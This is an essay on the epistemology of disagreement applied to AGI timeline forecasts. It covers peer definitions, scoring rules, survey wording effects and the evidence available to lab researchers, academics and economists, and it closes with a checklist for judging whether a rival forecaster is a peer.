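# Whether forecasters with short and long AI timelines should treat each other as epistemic peers

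## The dispute over AGI dates and the idea of a peer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do all or nearly all of the intellectual work people do. Scientists, economists and professional forecasters have published many estimates of when it will arrive, and these differ by decades. Little of this spread comes from forecasters not knowing the other side's case. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues at length against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but he describes the organisations that make them as full of competent, honest people from whom he has learned a good deal.

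Suppose two informed forecasters compare their estimates of when AGI will arrive. One thinks there is an even chance of AGI by 2029, the other by 2050. Both have followed the field for years, and neither can point to anything obvious that the other has missed. Each now knows that a well-informed person disagrees with them by some twenty years. The epistemology of disagreement is the branch of philosophy that studies how such a discovery should affect a belief. Perhaps each forecaster should move toward the other, or perhaps one or both may keep their original estimate. Much depends on whether they should regard each other as equals on this question, and before that on what exactly they disagree about.

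### What a timeline contains

An AGI timeline is a forecaster's probability distribution for when AI will reach a stated level of general ability, including some probability that this happens much later or never. People usually quote only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached that level.

In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord shows how much a single date leaves out. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known forecasters with short timelines, had a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. His 80% interval, which leaves a tenth of the probability outside at each end, ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. Someone who heard only "2030"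 would probably imagine a range of two or three years around it.

Most timelines have this lopsided shape, because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but can arrive arbitrarily late. The long tail on the right puts the median later than the peak. People have confused the two before. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027, and many news outlets reported the year as a firm prediction. In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

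### The range at the end of 2026

Recent AGI forecasts run from 2027 to the second half of the century. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give early dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which revises the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The Institute regularly polls superforecasters and a panel of AI scientists, economists, and industry and policy people. Superforecasters are people whom organisers of past forecasting tournaments picked out for their accuracy, mostly on short-term geopolitical questions. Ord's forecast falls between the two groups' dates.

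| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027, if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
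| Ord, for Forethought | 2026 | AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050, quartiles 2039 and 2065, if it happens before 2100 |

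The dates in the last column are for different events, so they don't represent a single dispute. An AI company could have a superhuman researcher running in its own data centres long before any product on sale outdoes strong professionals in every desk job at a set price. The forecasts also rest on different conditions. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a reader who expects a slowdown would put the date later. The Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that the event happens before 2100, and the median date of 2050 assumes that it does. A single person who gave both median answers would have an overall probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, that the event happens by 2050, and would reach 50% only in the later 2050s.

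A forecaster can give dates a decade apart without contradiction if they are for different events. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median estimate is that it will take another ten years after that point for AI to actually do even half of those jobs. An economist who forecasts the second event and an engineer who forecasts the first may therefore give different dates without disagreeing.

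Some disagreement remains, though, when people answer the same question. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each gave a probability distribution for the year in which AI could replace 99% of then-current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but Ord points out that the distributions overlapped a good deal. Zvi Mowshowitz had a narrower disagreement with Lifland and colleagues in November 2026. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he discussed their new forecast in detail and agreed with its direction, but still put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

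### What "short" and "long" have meant

The labels "short" and "long" are relative, and their meanings have changed a lot. Ord reports Helen Toner's account of how people used them before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. A short timeline then meant 10 to 20 years. People with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive in the next 30 years, were unsure it would arrive this century, and thought work on controlling it was premature. By that usage, Ord's median of 2038 is short, and the expert panel's 2050 falls between the two. Today "short" usually means a median within a few years and "long" means a median a decade or more away, so both forecasts now count as long.

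Individual forecasters have also revised their timelines, in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A few months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November, both expected a superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to build, in 2027. The camp a forecaster belongs to can therefore change over time. It also doesn't follow from their profession, since the Q1 update mentions researchers at AI companies who expected automated research sooner than the group did, and many others with longer timelines.

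### The restaurant bill

Philosophers call someone your epistemic peer on a question if, before learning their answer, you should think them as likely as you to be right. The standard example comes from David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). You and four friends finish dinner, can all see the total, and agree to add a 20% tip and split the cost evenly. You do the sum in your head and become highly confident that each share is $43. One of your friends does the same and becomes highly confident that it is $45.

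Christensen fills in the details so that nothing favours either of you. You have divided many bills together. You usually agree, and when you disagreed, she was right as often as you were. Neither of you is more tired or has drunk more wine tonight, and neither felt unusually sure or unsure of this sum. He concludes that you should lower your confidence in $43 and raise your confidence in $45. He also thinks you should end up about equally confident in the two figures, though he grants that this is less obvious.

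Simple arithmetic shows why equal credence is attractive. Suppose you and she each get such sums right with the same probability *r*, independently of each other. The chance that you are right and she is wrong is *r*(1 − *r*), and so is the chance that she is right and you are wrong. If your answers differ and one of you is right, it is therefore equally likely to be either of you, whatever the value of *r*. Being very good at mental arithmetic gives you no reason to favor your own answer, because she is just as good.

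Conciliationism is the view that you must move your belief toward a peer's when you learn that you disagree. Its strong form, the equal-weight view, holds that a peer's opinion counts exactly as much as your own, which in the restaurant case means splitting your confidence evenly between $43 and $45. On a steadfast view, you may sometimes keep your belief largely or wholly unchanged after learning that a peer disagrees. Philosophers on both sides describe peers in much the same way, but they disagree about how to respond to a peer's disagreement. Thomas Kelly, a critic of the equal-weight view, also imagines two people whose past records suggest they are about equally reliable, where there is no particular reason to think either has an advantage.

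Christensen discusses two writers who resist revising their views in response to disagreement. Peter van Inwagen observes that philosophers keep their theses even though people who are at least as well qualified, by every outward measure, reject them. He thinks that if this is never justified, philosophers must give up having views. Richard Foley argues more directly that I ordinarily have grounds to trust other people's opinions, but when someone's opinion contradicts mine, "by my lights, the person has become unreliable" on the matter. A conciliationist will object that this lets anyone dismiss critics simply for disagreeing. Many conciliationists therefore adopt an independence principle, which requires you to judge a rival's reliability without relying on the disputed reasoning. In the restaurant case, you may discount your friend's answer because she has drunk wine, but not because she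 got $45.

A disagreement is puzzling when I can find no difference in evidence or judgement that would explain it. Many disagreements do have such an explanation. If a friend thinks I probably had cereal this morning and I clearly remember having bacon and eggs, I have evidence she lacks. If she is sure her child is the best violinist in the school, and I have heard the child play as often as she has, her affection probably explains our disagreement. Christensen sees little or no reason for me to revise my view in either case.

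Both figures at the table are what forecasters call independent impressions, beliefs each person reaches from their own reasoning alone. An all-things-considered view is what you believe after giving other people's opinions due weight, and Christensen asks how to get from the first to the second. Published timelines are often already all-things-considered views. Alexander, for example, writes that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's current numbers.

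### Where the timeline case differs

Christensen's second example is closer to AGI forecasting. Two meteorologists trained together, study the same data and apply the same models, which takes some judgement about how similar one weather pattern is to another. One gives a 55% chance of rain tomorrow and the other 45%, and their past forecasts have scored equally well. Christensen thinks that here too each should move toward the other's forecast. But even these two will know by tomorrow night whether it rained, and they can compare their forecasts for hundreds of earlier days.

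Forecasters cannot check their AGI dates this way. AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody has a track record of predicting when it will arrive, and a forecaster whose median is 2050 may retire before finding out. Its arrival may also have no clear date. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers climb into thickening mist and cannot say at which step they entered the cloud, though later they all agree that they are above it. The Forecasting Research Institute deals with this by asking when most of its panelists will agree that AGI exists, which makes the question answerable but doesn't shorten the wait. In the restaurant case, you know that your friend is your equal from your long history of shared bills. Two AGI forecasters have to establish that they are equals from their records on other questions, or in some other way.

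Forecasts of AGI dates also differ in form from beliefs about one's share of a bill. If the share is $43, it is not $45, but forecasts with medians of 2030 and 2038 can mostly overlap. Kokotajlo's distribution, as Ord presents it, left 24% for dates after January 2037, and Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. One forecaster might say in public that AI could transform the world in a few years, and another that it will more likely take 10 to 20. Ord says both statements are true on his own distribution, and he suspects that a substantial part of the dispute comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. Where the distributions do differ, they may differ in the middle, in the width, or only in the tail. "Meeting halfway" can therefore mean different things, since averaging two medians can give a different date from averaging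 two sets of probabilities.

Finally, part of the evidence is private. Lifland and colleagues say the largest single influence on their move to 2027 was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic gave it internal data over about eleven weeks and let it interview staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to AI itself. Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceding that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. According to METR, much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation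 anyway.

Naam, by contrast, relies on figures that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. He takes them to show that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because it has not published figures of the same detail and quality. The two sides therefore rely partly on different companies' records, and outsiders cannot inspect the records behind METR's estimate in full. Unlike the friends in the restaurant, who could both look at the bill, neither Lifland nor Naam can fully share the evidence. A forecaster judging whether either is a peer must decide how much weight to give that evidence.

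## How to test whether a rival forecaster is your peer

Philosophers define an epistemic peer in two main ways, and a rival forecaster can meet one definition but not the other.

### Two definitions

Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, counts two people as peers on a question when they are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and equal in general intellectual virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Kelly adds that people can be objective about one subject and not another, so the comparison has to concern the subject in dispute. He also allows the equality to be approximate, as when we call two people the same height even though a precise enough measurement would find a difference.

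Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, instead counts a friend as your peer about a claim if you think that, supposing the two of you disagree about it, you are equally likely to be mistaken. He admits that this is not the usual meaning of the term. He defends it by imagining a friend who is clever, careful and well informed, but whom you expect to be the mistaken one if you disagree. It would be odd to call her your peer on that question.

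A superforecaster who knows little machine learning and a lab researcher who has never made scored forecasts are not peers in Kelly's sense, because their evidence is unequal. They could still be peers in Elga's sense if the researcher's knowledge and the superforecaster's practice made them equally likely to be right.

### Elga's test in numbers

Suppose I get questions of a certain kind right with probability *a*, you get them right with probability *b*, and our errors are independent. We disagree, and exactly one of us is right. The probability that it is me is

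*a*(1 − *b*) / [*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)].

If *a* and *b* are both 0.8, the probability that I am right when we disagree is 0.5, as it was for the two friends in the restaurant. If my accuracy is 0.8 and yours is 0.6, it is 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. I should then favour my own answer, but you will still be right in more than a quarter of our disagreements.

The same gap in accuracy matters more between very reliable people. Someone who is right 99% of the time should be 84% confident of being right when they disagree with someone who is right 95% of the time. If the two are right 55% and 51% of the time, the more accurate one should be only 54% confident. Long-range technology forecasting is probably closer to the second case, so a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival has little reason to discount the rival's view.

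When two forecasters disagree, shared errors make the more reliable one more likely to be right. If I am right 80% of the time, you are right 60% of the time, and our errors are independent, we are both right 48% of the time, and I should be 73% confident when we disagree. If we use similar data and methods, we might both be right 55% of the time. I am then right alone in 25% of cases and you are right alone in 5%, so I should be 83% confident when we disagree. If we are equally reliable, I should be 50% confident whether or not we share errors.

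Elga's test also takes into account what you learn about the circumstances of the disagreement. Suppose you know that your friend thinks badly in hot weather, and you were 80% confident that she would be the mistaken one if you disagreed on a hot day. When such a disagreement arises, you should be 80% confident that she is mistaken. Elga treats absurd answers the same way. Suppose you calculate that your share of a modest dinner is $28, and your friend says $280. Before doing the sum, you would have said that if her answer seemed insane to you, she was probably the one who had made a mistake. But if she finds your answer equally insane, and in past disagreements of this kind each of you has had to back down about half the time, you should be only 50% confident that she is the one who is wrong. A forecaster who finds a rival's date absurd should therefore find out how their own date looks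 to the rival.

### Scores in place of right answers

An AGI timeline can be more or less accurate, rather than simply right or wrong. If AGI arrives in 2034, a forecaster who gave that year a 4% chance did better than one who gave it 1%. Forecasters measure this accuracy with scoring rules. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. To score a whole timeline, one can apply the rule to a series of cut-off years and average the results.

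For timelines, then, a peer is someone whose forecast you would expect to score as well as yours if the two differed. The difficulty is that each forecaster can base this expectation on the very forecast in dispute. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by the end of 2030 a 70% chance and another gives it 10%. Their Brier scores will be 0.09 and 0.81 if it arrives by then, and 0.49 and 0.01 if it doesn't. Going by her own 70%, the first forecaster expects a score of 0.21 for herself and 0.57 for her rival. Going by his own 10%, the rival expects 0.09 for himself and 0.45 for her, so each concludes that the other is a much worse forecaster.

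Whenever two forecasters disagree, each will expect the other to get a worse Brier score, because people expect the best score from the probability they actually believe. If forecasters could use their disputed forecasts to rate each other, they would never count anyone who disagreed with them as a peer.

### What the independence principle permits

The independence principle rules out this kind of rating. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen states it as a ban on relying on "the reasoning behind my initial belief".

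The principle still lets me use facts about how I reasoned. In one of Christensen's cases, I work out my share of the bill with pencil and paper, check it, and repeat it on a reliable calculator, getting $43 every time. My friend seems to do the same but announces $45. Two careful people almost never get different answers this way, so something strange has happened. I know that I am not joking, lying or calculating without paying attention, and I can't be as sure of that about her, so I may stay confident in $43. This argument doesn't depend on my having got $43, and I could have worked it out before seeing the bill, so it doesn't beg the question against her.

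A forecaster may likewise give a rival less weight because the rival spent ten minutes on a survey question while the forecaster spent a year building a model. But the forecaster may not discount the rival for ignoring how much AI will speed up AI research if that speed-up is part of what they disagree about. A year of modelling also cannot justify the near-certainty of the calculator case. Christensen notes that methods that reliable almost never lead to disagreement, and careful people constantly disagree about AGI.

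Philosophers dispute the exact wording of the principle. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents counterexamples to Christensen's version and defends a revised one. Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, observes that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" could mean one particular run of reasoning or a general type. This distinction could matter to a forecaster who rebuilds a timeline model from scratch and gets the same date, because the second run is a new piece of reasoning of the same type.

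### Ann and Beth

It is harder to decide how much of one's own reasoning to set aside when judging whether someone is a peer. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she expects Beth to be the mistaken one and does not count her as a peer. If Beth judges Ann the same way, neither counts the other as a peer. Elga uses the case to answer the objection that giving peers equal weight would force people to suspend judgement on every controversial question. He thinks people have fewer peers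 on such questions than they might suppose.

One objection is that Ann is assuming she is right about souls and rights, which Beth also disputes, so perhaps Ann should treat the whole cluster as a single disagreement and set all of it aside. Elga replies that there would then be no fact about what Ann thinks of Beth's judgement. You can say what you think of Jennifer Lopez leaving aside what the tabloids report, but not leaving aside that the Earth exists, because too many of your other beliefs depend on it. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics or film criticism, but she would have to use her ethical views to decide whether those skills make someone better at ethics.

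People with short and long timelines also often disagree about related questions, such as how far larger training runs will take current methods, whether AI will soon automate most AI research, and whether slow adoption, physical work or scarce data will hold back AI's economic effects. A forecaster with a short timeline who thinks a rival is wrong about all three will expect the rival to be wrong about the date too, and the rival can reason the same way. If everyone does this, forecasters will mostly find peers within their own camp. Elga accepts something close to this result, saying that in practice we should defer most to people whose views on closely related matters resemble ours.

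But AGI forecasters have more in common than Ann and Beth. Both camps accept ordinary statistics, and they mostly agree about what past models could do and how much computing power went into them. Some of the linked questions, such as how well the next models do on a given test, also get answers within a year or two, so forecasters' records on them offer independent grounds for judging each other's reliability. Elga says that when two people share much of their outlook and disagree only about one issue and a few related ones, they may well be peers or nearly so. In that case, each must give the other's view significant weight. I think most timeline disputes between informed forecasters are of this kind.

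### Why true peers are rare

King (2012), in *Disagreement*, argues that people rarely meet a peer on the questions they care about. He sets four conditions. The two people must really disagree about the same claim, have the same relevant evidence, be equally disposed to respond to it well, and have good reason to think they meet the first three conditions. The last three are hard to meet on any moderately complex question.

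Even if only arguments count as evidence, two specialists usually know overlapping but not identical sets of them. King imagines a pair of philosophers who read the same books, attend the same conferences and keep matching logs of their hours of study, and he doubts that many real disputants go to such lengths. If experiences and intuitions also count, conversation cannot make the evidence equal, because a lab researcher can describe months of work with an unreleased model but cannot give the listener that experience. King thinks the most straightforward way to compare how well two people respond to evidence is to look at their track records, which are often hard to get.

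In reply to the objection that peers need only be roughly equal, King argues that many disputants are nowhere near equal even on fairly relaxed standards. If the standard is relaxed further, he argues, someone may have no reason to give way to a peer. Two detectives, Holmes and Mason, share all their evidence except one clue, which only Holmes has and which proves the defendant guilty. They have roughly equal evidence, but Holmes has no reason to give way. A forecaster who had read what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment might be in Holmes's position, but might also have gained little, since METR found much of that material ambiguous.

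King does not conclude that people can ignore those who disagree with them. It is usually unclear whose evidence or judgement is better, and he thinks this is a problem in itself. He suggests that a sceptic could use the principle that it is not rational for me to keep my belief if I have no reason to think my overall position makes me more likely to be correct than someone who disagrees.

### No reason for distrust, or good reason for trust

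Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, argues that a principle of this kind demands too much. She compares the No Independent Reason Principle with the Good Independent Reason Principle. The first requires me to move toward a rival's view unless I have independent reason to think that I am better informed or more likely to have reasoned well. The second requires me to move only if I have good independent reason to think that the rival is at least as well informed as I am and at least as likely to have reasoned well.

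The rules give different results when I know almost nothing about the other person, or when we disagree about so much that we have no common ground. Vavova imagines Zelda, who disagrees with me about everything. Once I set aside everything we dispute, I have no reason left to think that I am the better judge, so the No Independent Reason Principle requires me to revise all my beliefs. Vavova regards this as general scepticism, which isn't specific to disagreement. I also have no reason left to think that Zelda is my equal, so the Good Independent Reason Principle doesn't require me to revise any of them.

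It doesn't entitle me to call Zelda my inferior either. Kieran Setiya objects that if there is no fact about how reliable my opponent is, there should be no fact about what I ought to believe on the disputed question. Vavova answers that conciliationism covers only the evidence I get from learning that a credible person disagrees. Where that doesn't settle what I should believe, I have to judge by my other evidence.

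Zelda is very unlike any actual AGI forecaster, but the choice between the rules still matters for someone reading a survey. An anonymous respondent who answers "2060" gives the reader little reason to trust or distrust them. Under the stricter rule, the reader must revise their own forecast anyway, while under Vavova's preferred rule they need hardly revise it at all. The reader usually has some positive reason to trust a named rival whose methods and past work are public, and the strength of that reason matters. Vavova says that how far I should revise my view depends on how nearly equal I think we are and how confident I can be in that judgement.

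### Erdil and Barnett

In March 2025, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, released a conversation between two of its researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. They discussed when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. They were forecasting AI's economic effects rather than AGI itself, but both gave dates for the same threshold, so King's first condition is more or less met.

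Erdil and Barnett also had much the same evidence. Both knew that AI models could solve hard mathematical problems and write complex code but got stuck on simple practical tasks. Erdil described a puzzle in which one of 16 files contains a password, and an empty file means every lower-numbered file is empty too. The password must be in the last file, but the models of the time opened files at random. Erdil took such failures as a sign that AI lacked something deep, which he called agency. Barnett thought a few years of engineering might fix them.

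The two look like peers on Kelly's definition. They worked on the same subject at the same organisation, with access to the same data, and neither came across in the conversation as less careful or more biased than the other. They are less clearly peers by King's standard, because they had not compared every argument they knew, and we cannot infer from their shared employer that they judge evidence equally well.

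The result of Elga's test depends on what Barnett and Erdil set aside. Barnett thought only one or two major abilities were missing, and that more computing power, applied to methods such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), could supply them. Erdil expected further obstacles to appear as AI improved, and doubted that scaling up existing methods would be enough. If Barnett sets aside only his reasoning about the date, he can count Erdil's views on these questions against him, as Ann does with Beth, and Erdil can do the same to Barnett. If they set aside these linked questions too, they still have plenty of evidence about each other, including their training, their work together and the many points on which they agree. For example, both thought automating routine work could matter more for growth than automating brilliant research.

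Erdil's past forecasts were also some evidence. He said that he had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and how fast AI companies' revenue would grow, and he had shortened his timeline for AI that could do any remote job from about 40 years to about 30. Barnett could fairly count those misses, since events had settled them, but only alongside his own. Even if he concluded that he was right on such questions 60% of the time and Erdil 50%, the formula above would give him only a 60% chance of being the one who was right. The reasonable conclusion is that they were approximate peers, and that neither could dismiss the other's median by pointing to the views behind it.

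### A checklist

A forecaster can work through the following for any named rival, ideally before studying the rival's dates.

1. **Event.** Write down the event each of you is forecasting and any conditions, such as "no deliberate slowdown". If they differ, restate one forecast before going on.
2. **Evidence.** List what you have seen that the rival hasn't, and what the rival has probably seen that you haven't. Mark anything that could be decisive alone.
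3. **Method.** Note how long each of you worked on the forecast, how you made it, and what each of you stands to gain from a short or long date.
4. **Linked disputes.** List the related questions on which you disagree. Cross out every criticism of the rival that assumes you are right about one of them.
5. **What is left.** List the remaining grounds for comparing you, such as results on settled questions, relevant training and past work. Rate them strong, thin or absent.
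6. **The number.** Using only what is left, give the probability that the rival's forecast will score better than yours if the two differ. Near 50%, the rival is your peer. If nothing is left, leave this blank; a blank does not mean 50%, and it does not mean zero.
7. **Confidence.** Give the range within which that number could reasonably lie, and ask someone outside the dispute to fill in line 6 from the same list.

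## What each group of forecasters brings

A forecaster can apply that checklist to a rival whose methods are public, but often knows little about a rival except their job. People still draw strong conclusions from jobs. They suspect that staff at AI companies believe what suits their financial interests, and that professors have lost touch with the newest systems. A job does give some evidence about what a person has seen, how practised they are at forecasting, how well they understand the way AI improves, and what might bias them. The groups people often quote on AGI are superforecasters, academic AI researchers, economists, and lab researchers (people who do technical work at companies that build frontier AI models).

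### Lab researchers

Lab researchers can try models that nobody outside their company has used, and they can see its internal measurements. Outsiders can now see some of these measurements too. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) gathers what the companies had disclosed by November 2026. Anthropic reported that its Claude models had written more than 90% of the code its staff were adding to the company's codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much it speeds up research, since agents might spend five days on experiments that no person would have thought worth running.

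METR's assessment of Anthropic addressed speed directly, but METR could make it only because Anthropic gave METR's staff access. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic says it is letting six people from METR into its offices, where they can consult its researchers much as an employee would, but the company decides how much access they get.

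The reaction to METR's assessment gives a rough idea of how far such evidence can move a forecast. Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. He then moved his median to 2027, roughly a year earlier. That is a large change for someone who expected the event so soon, but small compared with the two decades between the camps. Zvi argues that people should have made a large part of this update months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace. If he is right, anyone willing to believe the companies could have had part of the lab researchers' advantage. Lab staff may still know more than METR could publish, given how much Anthropic redacted.

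Lab researchers also have money at stake. Many own shares in their employer, which are worth more if investors expect AGI soon. It is hard to tell how far this shifts anyone's forecast, but people with similar motives have given dates several years apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's post *Introducing LEAP* collects predictions by company leaders, who have the strongest commercial motive. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI that was better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected something he could reasonably call AGI in five to ten years, perhaps toward the lower end.

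People who leave a lab job do not always abandon the beliefs associated with it. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that an Anthropic researcher quit, warning that the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of rushing toward superintelligence. This is a counterexample to the idea that only an employee would take the prospect of superintelligence seriously, but one resignation cannot show how pay affects the people who stay.

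Self-selection is a separate problem. Suppose half of all AI researchers expect AGI within ten years, and that they are three times as likely as the rest to take a job at a frontier lab. Three-quarters of the researchers who join labs will then already expect AGI within ten years, before seeing any internal results. Agreement among lab researchers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. But selection doesn't make any one of them a worse judge, whereas a financial interest might. If a researcher joined as a sceptic and shortened her timeline after seeing internal results, selection can't explain her change of mind, which makes it useful evidence. It is therefore worth asking lab researchers what they believed before they joined.

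### Academic AI researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier labs and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that AI would bring explosive growth. Better evidence, pay and self-selection could each produce such a divide. The divide did not extend to every question, as 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

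Academics have a professional reason to be cautious. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces their dislike of speculation to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for overpromising. Researchers learned to stress rigorous results over predictions. This could bias academics toward long timelines, or toward not stating a timeline at all, much as a financial interest could bias lab staff toward short ones. The same paper observes that AI researchers would now struggle to name a concrete task that AI surely won't be able to do soon.

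The largest body of evidence on this group comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which surveyed people who publish at top AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) reports the latest round, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the main results. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses in December 2024, and about 10% replied. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2042 there will be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

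Some of these respondents are company researchers, who publish at the same venues as academics. But frontier companies have published less there in recent years, and according to the survey paper, the sample probably under-represents their staff. Respondents also gave their answers almost two years before publication, so the date of 2042 doesn't reflect any progress made in 2025 or 2026.

### Tasks and occupations

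AI Impacts also asks when all *occupations* will be fully automatable, and the answers are much later. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that this wording had already produced "strikingly later estimates" in 2016. The years below are when the combined forecasts reach a 50% probability.

| Survey round | Machines can do every task | All occupations are automatable | Gap |
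|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap has nearly halved, but the forecasts still put the occupations milestone after the tasks milestone, which is inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. Anyone who gives a 50% chance to the first event by 2047 must therefore give at least 50% to the second by then. Yet in the journal article on the 2023 round, which Korzekwa co-wrote, the combined forecast for occupations reached only 10% by 2037 and did not reach 50% until 2116.

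AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that most survey questions go to a random fraction of respondents, so the two dates probably come largely from different people and don't show that individual researchers contradicted themselves. But random assignment makes those groups alike in other respects, so a gap of decades between their answers must come mainly from the difference in questions.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats the occupations question as one about economic deployment as well as capability. That reading would make the later date coherent, since companies may take decades to adopt what machines can already do. But the question concerns when occupations become *automatable*, though respondents may have read adoption into it anyway. Or they may have pictured something like a test problem when they read "task" and the whole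 working life of a nurse or a plumber when they read "occupation". Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, but think differences in definition and wording may contribute.

Neither 2042 nor 2098 can be given alone as the date AI researchers expect, though a writer can accurately quote whichever fits their own timeline. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski combines the two questions from the 2023 round. In his analysis, the median expert gave a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations would be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103.

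The wording effect also matters to how much weight a single respondent deserves. Someone with a detailed model of AI progress would probably give similar dates under either wording. Respondents spend about 15 minutes on the whole survey, so many of their answers are presumably first impressions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint on the 2023 round, acknowledges that the participants have no known special skill at forecasting and treats the framing effects as evidence against their accuracy. But it also places AI researchers among the people best able to make informed guesses, because they know the technology and have watched it develop.

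With a response rate of 10%, the people who answered may not be typical of those invited. AI Impacts tries to limit this problem by paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague about the topic. In 2023, when 15% replied, it also compared respondents with non-respondents. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence earlier. So at least one known bias made the survey's date later than a representative sample would have given.

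### Economists

Economists study how fast firms adopt a working technology, which jobs it replaces, and what holds back growth when one part of production becomes cheap. They have less direct knowledge of how AI systems gain new abilities. Their expertise is therefore more relevant to definitions of AGI that include the cost of human labour or a rate of economic growth than to definitions a system could meet inside a laboratory.

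Karger and colleagues (2026) compared economists with AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Part of their survey asked respondents to forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as some in Silicon Valley predict. HCAMag reports that in that scenario roughly 10 million people could permanently leave the American labour force by 2050, and wealth would become more concentrated than at any time since before the Second World War.

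Conditional questions can help forecasters identify what they disagree about. An economist who forecasts ordinary growth through 2050 might think AI will improve slowly, or might think it will improve quickly while regulation, physical work and cautious employers delay its effects. Only the first view conflicts with that of a lab researcher who expects AGI soon. The researcher can find out which view the economist holds by asking what growth they would expect if AGI arrived in 2030.

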